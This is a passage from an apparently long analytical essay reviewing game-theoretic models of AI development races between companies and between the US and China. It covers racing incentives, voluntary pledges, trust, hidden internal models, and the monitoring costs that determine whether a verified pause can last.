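Putting these results back into the payoff formula gives each company about 0.48 in the race (R) and 1.6 under the common rule (C). A company that went back to 50 percent research while the other two kept the rule would almost certainly win the prize and get about 2.2 (T), even though it would raise the chance of catastrophe from 6 to about 40 percent. The only company keeping the rule would get about 0.38 (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma with a strong temptation to defect, so a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not last.

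### The number of companies

Each added company makes the others less willing to wait, because it gives them one more rival to take the prize from and leaves each with a smaller fraction of the total hazard. The reduction a racing company requires from a month of delay rises from 5.0 percent with two companies to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same regardless of the number of companies, so the rise in risk from 53 to 81 percent comes entirely from companies going faster. If each added company instead brings its own hazard, each may slow down as the number of companies grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five.

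The jump to 95 percent research is hard to believe, though the direction of the effect is more plausible. With the other 5 percent going to safety, the company has no compute left for customers. It can do without them only because revenue earned before the end of the takeoff period has no value in the model. A real company has to pay for its chips and serve its customers, so it would probably stop well short of 95 percent.

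*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, companies divide resources between speed and safety, so going faster means taking fewer precautions. The industry's total resources are fixed, whereas in Gan's model each new company brings its own compute. Splitting the fixed total among more companies moves resources from safety to speed, which makes the race faster and more dangerous.

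In their model, a company expects to gain from reaching AGI when the number of companies is below a critical level. With more companies than that, it expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A company in that position could sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

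Whether limits on compute help also depends on the critical number. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. But in a market with few companies, extra resources can lower the risk because companies spend some of them on safety, so a cap on compute could raise it. This can't happen in Gan's model, where the share of resources spent on safety is fixed.

Competition can make companies delay a release as well as rush it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. If the first to release gains a large market share, both may release too early, especially when their technologies are so alike that they are likely to be safe or unsafe together. But each may also wait to see what happens to the other, and then fewer release early than would be best for the two jointly. This argument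 assumes that an unsafe product can be withdrawn, so it fits unreliable software better than a system that has escaped human control.

### What one company's restraint achieves

When only one of Gan's three companies adopts the common rule's pace, the risk falls to 57 percent, mostly because that company's own contribution is removed. If its rivals carried on as before, the risk would be about 61 percent. The last four points come from the rivals slowing to 35 percent research.

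The rivals slow so little because they are still competing with each other. With the third company very unlikely to win, each has almost an even chance of the prize. The same calculation as before then gives a required reduction of about 7.5 percent a month, not much below 8.3. The payoff of the company that held back falls by about a fifth, from 0.48 to 0.38, despite a better chance of survival. Each rival's payoff roughly doubles, to 1.0.

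Milder restraint lowers the risk by less in absolute terms. If one company cuts research to 10 percent of its compute, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do. If the cut is to 5 percent, the risk falls to 65 percent with one company and 40 percent with all three.

Rivals may not slow down in response to a small cut. A company that eases off improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize. That gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful, but it also means a month's lead shifts their odds by more, which is a reason to hurry. Gan shows that with N companies, the reason for caution is stronger if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times a company's business without it. With two companies, any prize is enough. With three, the threshold is 3, which is the value Gan assumes, so rivals do not react to a small cut. With four, the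 prize would have to be worth more than eight times the business.

The UChicago Harris model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a more hopeful result. If a company credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. Gan's formula gives the same result for two companies. A small cut in speed barely hurts the first company, because it was already close to its best speed, and its rival's slowdown makes it safer and more likely to win. With three companies, the rivals don't react, so the first company gains nothing by slowing down first. A pledge by one company is therefore more likely to work in a contest between two clear leaders than in today's more crowded field.

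### Safety requirements and the White House Accord

A government could require more safety research without limiting the speed of development. In Gan's model this reduces the danger, but companies undo part of the reduction by speeding up. More safety research makes each level of capability less dangerous, so a month of delay removes less hazard and is no longer worth 8.3 percent to anyone.

If every company must put 10 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5, racing companies raise their research share from 50 to 59 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 67.5 percent. At 25 percent safety, they put all of the remaining 75 percent into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 54 percent. With the same safety share, a common rule would lower it to 4 percent.

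Better safety research has a similar effect. If it became a quarter more productive and companies kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

The offset disappears when a company has no rivals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single company under a regulator that shifts compute from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, and leaves capability research alone. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower.

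Gan applies the racing model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Because the Accord sets no limit on speed, each company in the model still gains as much by arriving early and puts half its compute into research. Turning the Accord's audits into law would not change this.

That is nearly true by construction. The companies in the model choose their speed according to the prize and the hazard, and audits affect only the hazard. If audits led companies to do more or better safety research, the figures above suggest how much that would help. The model can't estimate whether audits would have this effect, or how much danger an auditor might catch directly.

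### Publishing every finding

Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for every company to publish its capability research immediately. They would then all work from the same knowledge and reach each capability level together, so none could get ahead.

The problem of hazard that falls on others also disappears, though less obviously. A company's research now moves everyone forward, but each company supplies only a third of the total. If a company adds research that would have brought its own arrival forward by a month when it worked alone, everyone arrives a third of a month earlier and the hazard rises by a third of V. The company therefore gains a third of 0.25 percent and loses a third of V, so it stops where V is 0.25 percent, the same point as under the common rule. If the companies shared the prize but kept their research private, the requirement would still be 0.75 percent.

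Real publication would fall short of this. If a company published its findings a few months late, it would have a lead of that length, and some of the competition would return. Companies could also keep their best work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. Gan counts only the danger that people lose control of AI, so the calculation leaves out what criminals might do with the published methods.

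### Testing the inputs

The main inputs (the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies) are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them only "for the sake of example". The group's more detailed forecasts are no more certain. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that the group's forecasting model has 33 parameters and that changing just one could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

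The same worked example gives a risk of 40 percent under the group's proposed risk cap, with the United States staying ahead of China. Gan uses this figure to set how much safety research reduces risk, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. The benefit of delay in Gan's model therefore depends on a judgement originally made about a different policy, the risk cap.

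The assumed split of compute may also be somewhat off. It gives customers 45 percent at full speed, but according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, which Gan cites in the paper on safety research, at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to paying customers. This matters little for the risk. If racing companies put 75 percent of their compute into research instead of 50, the chance of catastrophe rises only from 75 to 79 percent.

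Gan also runs the model with a lower risk, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. This is close to the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over this century. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. A racing company accepts a month's delay only for a risk reduction of at least 1.7 percent, about seven times the reduction required under the common rule, compared with 33 times at the higher risk. Companies still race, but they have less to gain from an agreement.

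Gan's explanation of the race fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, a month's delay removes only 0.63 percent of hazard, less than the 0.75 percent that companies would require even if there were no prize to compete for. Impatience and disregard for others' risk are then enough to push them past 50 percent research. The median AI researcher's estimate falls in this range, although the surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general.

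If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, 50 percent research is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest. The same total danger falls in fewer months, so each month spent with a capable model is more dangerous, and getting through the period quickly has a safety benefit of its own. With a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better to research at full speed or to nearly stop. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months, so a takeoff shorter than 13 months is plausible.

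The model still predicts a race, though, even when it cannot be fitted to the assumed speed. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the 18-month case, companies facing a nine-month takeoff put 95 percent of their compute into research and finish in seven months, with a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule still cuts that chance to about 10 percent.

**Weaker safety research.** The case for delay depends most on safety research working. If it accomplished nothing, a slower pace would only prolong the time spent with dangerous models, and companies would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule. If safety research is three-quarters as productive as assumed, companies race at 95 percent research and the risk is 89 percent, but a common rule still lowers it to 7 percent. If it is half as productive as assumed, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all three companies choose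 the same speed.

Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. A regulator therefore has to set rules without knowing this. In the paper's scenario, a government could limit the hazard to roughly 1 percent a month and the delay to 12 months only if safety research were at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

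In the racing model, companies choose a speed once and cannot change it when a rival pulls ahead or breaks a promise. This is partly why the pledge to follow the common rule fails in the model: a company that breaks the pledge takes the prize while the others keep to the agreed pace. In reality, they would notice its new models and speed up.

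## Models of rivals who watch each other over time

When rivals can see and respond to each other's moves, their responses can serve as the penalty for breaking an agreement. The simplest model repeats the two-by-two game round after round. Under a rule called a grim trigger, both parties show restraint until one breaks the agreement, and then both race forever.

### Repeated play

Suppose a party weights the next round by a factor w between 0 and 1 relative to the current one, the round after that by w squared, and so on. The factor is low if the party is impatient or thinks the game may end soon. Keeping the agreement yields C in every round, for a weighted total of C/(1 − w). Breaking it yields T once and R in every later round, for a total of T + wR/(1 − w). Keeping it is at least as good when w is at least (T − C)/(T − R). With C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, the threshold is 0.7/2.2,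 or about 0.32.

The threat to race is credible in a prisoner's dilemma because racing is the best response to a rival that races, but it is harsher than necessary. If the parties instead race for one round and then return to restraint, a party that cheats gains 0.7 now and loses 1.5 in the next round, so giving the next round 0.47 times the weight of the current one is enough to deter cheating. A short punishment also does less damage when an accusation turns out to be false.

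Restraint is harder to sustain when breaches are detected slowly. If a breach goes unnoticed for n rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and w to the power n must be at least 0.32 for restraint to hold. With monthly rounds, w must be at least 0.83 if discovery takes six months and 0.91 if it takes a year. Neither is very demanding, since a monthly weight of 0.91 means valuing payoffs a year from now at about a third of payoffs today.

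In repeated play, rivals can't punish a breach that wins the contest outright. Say a breach has probability k of giving a decisive lead, after which the cheat gets T in every round. The required weight becomes 0.32/(1 − k). At k = 0.5 it is 0.64, and once k passes 0.68 no amount of patience is enough, because the cheat will probably escape punishment. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that arms control close to superintelligence would be unstable because breakout would be too easy.

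A known final round causes a different problem. Both parties race in that round because no punishment can follow. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and the agreement unravels back to the start. A takeoff period also has an end, though nobody knows the date. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) avoids the unravelling by assuming that a player follows the grim trigger with the same probability in every round, and so can't plan to cheat only at the end. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 for T, C and R, restraint then holds in any game of three rounds or more. The assumption may describe an organisation with fixed habits, but it is a poor description of a government that is free to reconsider every month.

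*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) points out that results on repeated games usually assume perfect observation and known payoffs. These results also treat every round as the same game, but AI companies keep their capabilities from one month to the next, and the danger changes as they advance. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh include both the carryover and the changing danger in their models.

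### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, first released in July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. They assume that a company that stops can't restart, arguing that rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A company that has stopped still profits from what it has already built, though a rival that continues reduces those profits. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, the most advanced technology that either company has, so it ends once both have stopped.

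If both companies can see each other perfectly, the race has a ceiling, a level beyond which a company would rather stop even if its rival has already stopped. When the two are level and the rival has stopped, going further increases the company's profits but exposes all of its profits to the hazard. At first, the rate at which profits grow is higher than the hazard, and the ceiling is the level at which the two are equal.

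Suppose both companies are still running when they reach the ceiling. If A stops, B sees it at once. B is then racing a frozen rival, so it prefers to stop too. The same holds if B stops first. Each company can work out in advance that stopping would end the race, so neither has a reason to go on. The argument extends to more than two companies, since each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and reason the same way.

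The frontier also has a floor, which is the level where a company would stop if its rival had made no progress. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, a company's product gains value at a rate of 30 percent per unit of progress, and the market goes mostly to whoever is ahead. When the two companies are level, competition for market share adds another 50 percent to the reward for advancing. The hazard starts at 0.2 per unit and grows at a rate of 40 percent. Their formulas then put the floor at 1.9 units of progress and the ceiling at 3.5. If the companies split the market evenly whatever happened, both would stop at 1.0. So perfect observation ends the race, but only after the companies have gone much further than either would without competition for the market.

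### When news travels slowly

A stop may be hard to see from outside. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a company learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay the company that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing.

The numerical example assumes an extreme case in which a race brings catastrophe after one period on average. Measured in multiples of current profit per period, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74. A company that stops first risks losing 0.44 for a chance to gain nearly 9. The gamble is worthwhile as long as the rival takes less than 15 periods on average to notice, although at that limit the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing before the catastrophe.

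If news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, racing forever is an equilibrium. Each company would stop if it expected the other to hear about it in time, but neither expects that. Endless racing isn't certain, because equilibria in which both stop still exist.

When news arrives faster, every equilibrium in this example ends in a stop, but each company would like the other to stop first. If the average delay is a tenth of a period, the company that stops second gets about 9.5 and the one that stops first gets about 8.9. While they hold out for that extra 0.6, both lose roughly 7.5 per period, so neither can sensibly hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

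### Trust

So far each company has been certain that its rival would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust, which their August revision calls perceived rationality, is a company's estimate of the chance that its rival is not the kind that never stops. With an average delay of two periods and the other numbers as before, the possible levels of trust divide into three zones.

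- **Below 9 percent**, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- **Between 9 and 17 percent**, stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria.
- **Above 17 percent**, stopping together is still an equilibrium, and there is a limit on how badly things can go. At 50 percent trust, two companies that are both willing to stop race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the race in the example is very deadly, with a hazard of 1 per period. If the hazard is 0.6, the same formulas give no middle zone, and every equilibrium is an endless race unless trust is above 38 percent.

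When trust is low, faster detection can do harm before it helps. Suppose two companies have agreed to stop on the same day, and trust, meaning the chance that the rival is willing to stop, is about 8 percent. Each company can stop as agreed or keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. If the rival never stops, waiting protects the company and raises its payoff by 0.44, or 0.40 after weighting by the chance that the rival is unwilling. If the rival does stop, waiting prolongs the danger. With an average delay of four periods, this lowers the company's payoff by 5.9, or 0.49 after weighting by the 8 percent chance, so the company does better to stop on the agreed day.

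If the average delay falls to one period, a company loses only 0.26 by waiting for confirmation, on the same weighting, while the protection is still worth 0.40. Both companies then prefer to wait, so neither stops and there is nothing to confirm. For this level of trust, every equilibrium is an endless race when the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods. Below 0.56 periods, a company gains by stopping first, because a willing rival will follow soon enough. Even with instant news, two willing companies could still race forever with a probability of up to 30 percent.

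An agreement to stop on a fixed date can survive when monitoring is poor, because a company would lose a lot by waiting to check on its rival, and when monitoring is very good, because it would lose little by stopping first. The agreement may fail in between, so improving monitoring a little at a time could undermine it. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A company that could restart after finding that its rival had kept racing would lose much less by keeping its word, so it would have less reason to wait.

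### Whether danger deters

In the main model, a higher hazard makes companies stop earlier. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can reverse if the danger persists after everyone has stopped, as when AI models already in use remain dangerous. A company then faces the existing hazard whether or not it stops, and stopping only prevents the hazard from growing. It stops when the growth in its profits falls below the growth in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard.

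With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard that rises by 0.08 per unit of progress, the company stops once its profit growth falls below 27 percent if the hazard is currently 0.2. If the hazard is already 1.0, it continues until its profit growth falls below 7 percent, because it has so little future left to protect that a bit more danger hardly matters. An agreement among companies that already think they are in great danger might therefore be harder to reach than one made earlier.

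*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and finds that the size of the catastrophe does not deter players from deploying. In its model, each player chooses when to deploy a technology in a contest where the winner takes nearly everything. A player suffers the same loss from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss does not affect its choice between them. Greater danger even widens the range of conditions in which players rush to deploy at an expected loss.

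The models differ on whether one company's choice changes the danger it faces. If a rival will deploy regardless, a company that holds back gives up the prize without becoming any safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, holding back can lead the rival to stop, so a greater danger is a stronger reason to hold back. The more pessimistic model is a fair description of rivals that can't see or don't respond to each other's restraint.

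### Slowing down and resuming

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. Two companies can each choose any speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate a with its own progress and shrink at rate b with its rival's.

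The companies can pace the frontier, with both advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold, or they can race. If both start at the threshold and the discount rate is r, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) times current yearly profit. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant h per year, racing forever is worth 1/(r − a + b + h) times current yearly profit.

With r = 0.08, a − b = 0.05 and g = 0.5, meaning that safety advances at half of full speed, pacing is worth 1/0.055, or 18.2. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, racing is worth 1/0.04, or 25, so both companies prefer to race. At 4 percent, racing is worth 1/0.07, or 14.3, so both prefer to pace. Racing and pacing are worth the same at 2.5 percent.

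Each company controls only its own speed, so comparing these two values is not enough to predict what the companies will do. The plan is an equilibrium only if neither company would gain by departing from it alone.

A company that breaks away from pacing and races pushes the frontier forward exactly as fast as two racing companies would, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race. It also earns at least as much, since its rival is never ahead. Because a company can always secure the value of a joint race this way, pacing can't last if a joint race is worth more. If pacing is worth more, the rival can deter a breakaway by racing in response. The rival sees the breakaway immediately, so the company that cheats never gets the head start that makes T attractive in the repeated game.

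A separate calculation shows when a company does better to race. Suppose it leads by a year's progress and its rival never slows down. The leader could hold to the safety threshold by moving at half speed for two years, while its rival catches up. It would make a year's less progress than if it had raced, which would reduce its profits by a proportion a, but it would avoid two years of hazard. If a is 0.10, the leader does better to keep racing unless the hazard is above 5 percent a year.

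For a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's exact cutoffs are (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.05(1 − g) and 0.10(1 − g).

| Hazard above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Racing only |
| 2.5% to 5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

At 4 percent, then, the companies are in something like a stag hunt.

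When the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with an average they call the effective hazard. A higher hazard and faster safety progress both favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2 percent, because racing then adds less growth. Patience also favours pacing, but only if the hazard increases as the frontier moves further from the threshold, since patient companies care more about the dangerous later years. Safety progress alone may not remove the racing equilibrium. When the hazard rises steadily with distance, both cutoffs stay above zero even as g approaches full speed.

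Safety work that moves the threshold forward faster therefore makes pacing easier to sustain. But work that only reduces the danger of being beyond the threshold lowers h, which could push the companies back into the region where racing is the only option. Gan's model of competing labs has a similar offset.

The cutoffs also rise in proportion to profit growth. If a and b were ten times as large, pacing could hold only if the hazard reached 25 percent a year. The profit growth in the example is small compared with Anthropic's recent revenue growth.

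An agreement is harder to reach when the companies start above the threshold, because they have to pause until safety catches up, earning nothing extra and still facing the hazard. At 4 percent, with the other values unchanged, the formulas give about 4.2 years as the longest pause two level companies would accept. In that time, safety advances by the equivalent of about 2.1 years of full-speed progress. If the frontier is further ahead than that, both companies prefer to keep racing. So companies that could have kept an agreement early may be unable to make one later, even though the danger is the same and they understand it equally well.

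### Hidden internal models

A company's best internal model may be well ahead of anything it has released. To capture this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag. A rival sees a model only once the company deploys it, which is also when the model starts to produce profits and danger.

A company that stops pacing can now race in secret for the length of the lag. If the lag is one year and safety advances at half speed, the company gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. Its rival can race in response but never closes that lead. Companies keep pacing only if the lag is short enough that the lead is not worth the race that follows.

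How short depends on how strong the rivalry is. The next table varies only the strength of the rivalry. It keeps r = 0.08, g = 0.5, a − b = 0.05 and a hazard of 4 percent, so pacing is still worth 18.2 and open racing 14.3.

| Growth from own progress (a) | Loss from rival's progress (b) | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 15 years |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 2.1 years |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 6 months |

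In the first row, companies barely hurt each other, and secrecy hardly matters. In the last row, a year's lead multiplies a company's profits by about 2.6 at its rival's expense, and hiding progress for more than six months is enough to break the agreement. AI companies that compete for the same customers with similar products are probably closer to the last row.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag, because even an undetected breach isn't worth the danger. Secrecy matters between the cutoffs, where pacing depends on the threat of a race. But joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag under the weaker test Fudenberg and Koh use here, which requires only that neither company would gain by changing its plan at the outset.

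A company may therefore gain by giving up its own secrecy. If it can commit to showing its internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, its rival has less reason to fear a hidden lead and can pace with less risk. This only works if the evaluators see everything, because the rival would still learn late about any project hidden from them.

### More rivals, other beliefs and an unknown threshold

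Both papers focus on two companies. With perfect observation, the argument about stopping also applies to larger groups, but the results on delay, trust and hidden models cover only pairs. Adding rivals is likely to weaken trust the most. If a company thinks each of four rivals is 90 percent likely to follow its lead, and treats their choices as independent, the chance that all four follow is only 66 percent. This loss of trust would add to the faster racing that Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find when there are many competitors.

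Both papers also assume that the companies agree about the size of the hazard. In the worked example, a company that estimates it at 1 percent a year will race whatever its rival threatens, and, as in the one-shot games, one such company is enough to start a race. Both papers treat monitoring as free, unlike Gan's model of an agreement between two states. Experiments are needed to test whether people reciprocate as the equilibria require.

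*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that everyone knows where the safety threshold lies, which is perhaps its largest simplification. In practice the threshold isn't visible, and companies could easily believe they were at it when they were slightly past it. They would then move slowly and still face the hazard. With a hazard of 4 percent a year, pacing just beyond the threshold is worth 1/(0.08 + 0.04 − 0.025), or 10.5, which is less than the 14.3 from racing. On these numbers, pacing is the better choice only if the companies are at least 49 percent sure that they have put the threshold in the right place. A small mistake lowers the payoff this much because the example's hazard jumps to its full level as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. If the hazard rose gradually, pacing slightly too far ahead would lower the payoff much less.

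## Models of a verified pause between two states

Fudenberg and Koh treat monitoring as free, but two rival states would have to pay for it, and neither would pay more than it gained from the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan includes that limit in a model of how long the United States and China could keep up a pause that either might secretly break. The paper's test case is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project.

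### Plan A

Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They raise a common ceiling on AI capability step by step until AI matches top human experts in 2035, pause there for five years, and then restart.

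Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two governments would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips, and move almost all of those to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

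Gan's formulas give a similar answer. Suppose a secret project had 1.5 percent of the leader's chips, used them all for research and never got any more. It would need about 15 years to get through the takeoff period that the leader could get through in 18 months. The paper is about a larger breach, in which a country secretly restarts its whole research program.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the plan happens.

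### How long a lead lasts

A pause gives a cheat time to catch up, so Gan first works out how long catching up takes. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the follower's own research adds *a* to its capability each month, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap G. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. Diffusion therefore fades as the gap closes. The catch-up time is

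ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the catch-up time divided by the original lead in months is

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

Without diffusion this ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and the ratio is 2, so the same lead lasts a year. In Gan's full calibration, the follower's own research is so slow that the leader could match it with 1.7 percent of its compute.

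A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. To do that, it needs to devote only about 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research. But the 0.06 percent that was best for three American companies with no foreign rival is too little, and the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

The six-month lead is a judgement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months. If diffusion supplied four-fifths of China's progress and the United States halted, China would close a four-month lead in eight months and an eight-month lead in 16. For a four-month lead to last a year, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of China's progress. An eight-month lead would last a year if diffusion supplied 58 percent.

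There is evidence that diffusion matters, but not of how much it matters. In testimony to the House committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood cited a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Slowing down while the rival races

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, with the leader's AI program contributing 67 percentage points and the follower's 13. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent. The leader can't pause for longer without losing its lead. Halving the rate of diffusion through better security would let it pause for 15 months, which would lower the risk to 18 percent.

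Some rules that make the leader's own program safer raise the global risk. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the risk from the leader's program alone from 75 to 65 percent, but with the follower racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research lowers the leader's own risk to 68 percent and raises the global risk to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, so the follower almost catches up when models are most capable, and there are two very dangerous programs instead of one.

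A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period does better. If the leader puts 5 percent of its compute into capability research, 25 percent into safety and the rest into serving customers, the global risk is 41 percent.

This conflicts with the preferences of the AI Futures Project, which wants to slow down late and favours a risk ceiling over other rules. But the group would loosen its ceiling if China sped up, while the ceiling in Gan's model is fixed. Kokotajlo also hopes that China would match an American slowdown, whereas Gan's follower keeps racing even if the leader slows down.

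The result also depends on Gan's assumption that danger ends everywhere once either country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner can then stop the other's program. If the follower's program instead runs to completion, the two rules make almost no difference to the risk, which is 99 percent in a race, 99 percent with the ceiling and 97 percent with the rule about older models.

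A mutual pause can last longer than 12 months because neither side falls behind. If both comply and do safety research, the risk is 27 percent after a one-year pause, 7 percent after two years and 2.3 percent after three. These figures depend on the same assumption about the end of the danger. Without it, the risk with a two-year pause is still 79 percent, because the follower eventually finishes its own, less careful program.

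### The price of deterrence

In Gan's agreement game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance. Inspectors have some chance each month of discovering a secret advance.

Discovering a breakout helps only within the response window, the time in which the other side can still respond before the breakout gives a decisive advantage. Gan sets this window equal to the follower's catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting. If the discovery comes in time, the other side can restart, and both get the payoff of a race (R). Otherwise the cheater gets T and the other side gets S. The payoffs are the standard values, C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6.

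An agreement has to pass two tests. The first concerns deterrence. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and 3.2 if they don't, while a country that complies gets 2.5. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time is at least

(T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 32 percent.

This is the same ratio that set the required patience in repeated play.

If inspectors discover a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which means inspectors must take no more than about 31 months on average to find a secret program.

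The second test is whether both countries would accept that much monitoring. Gan assumes that it reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m. An agreement is worth C − R = 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Together, the two tests require a response window of at least 0.383/0.056, which is 6.89 months before rounding. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still 0.64 more than it would get from a race.

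Deterrence in this sense can hold even if a breakout would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that doubts its rival's rationality may find that rate hard to accept, but cutting it to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, over three times what the agreement is worth.

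Several weak checks can together be strong enough to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a state that wants to hide its cheating must evade every check every time, so defenders can add checks until cheating is no longer worthwhile. In Gan's example, two independent checks would be enough if each had an 18 percent chance of catching a breakout in time.

Passing both tests makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each country expects the other to cheat, each still does better by cheating, even after both have signed and paid.

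### Why the window shrinks

Chip factories keep working during a pause, so the later a country abandons it, the more compute that country has. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the follower could close it faster afterward.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
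| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9 the window is shorter than 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth, so both countries would rather race. A fixed inspection standard, such as finding a secret program within ten months, would also fail. That is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow after a year, when a follower that breaks out needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

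The exact month depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
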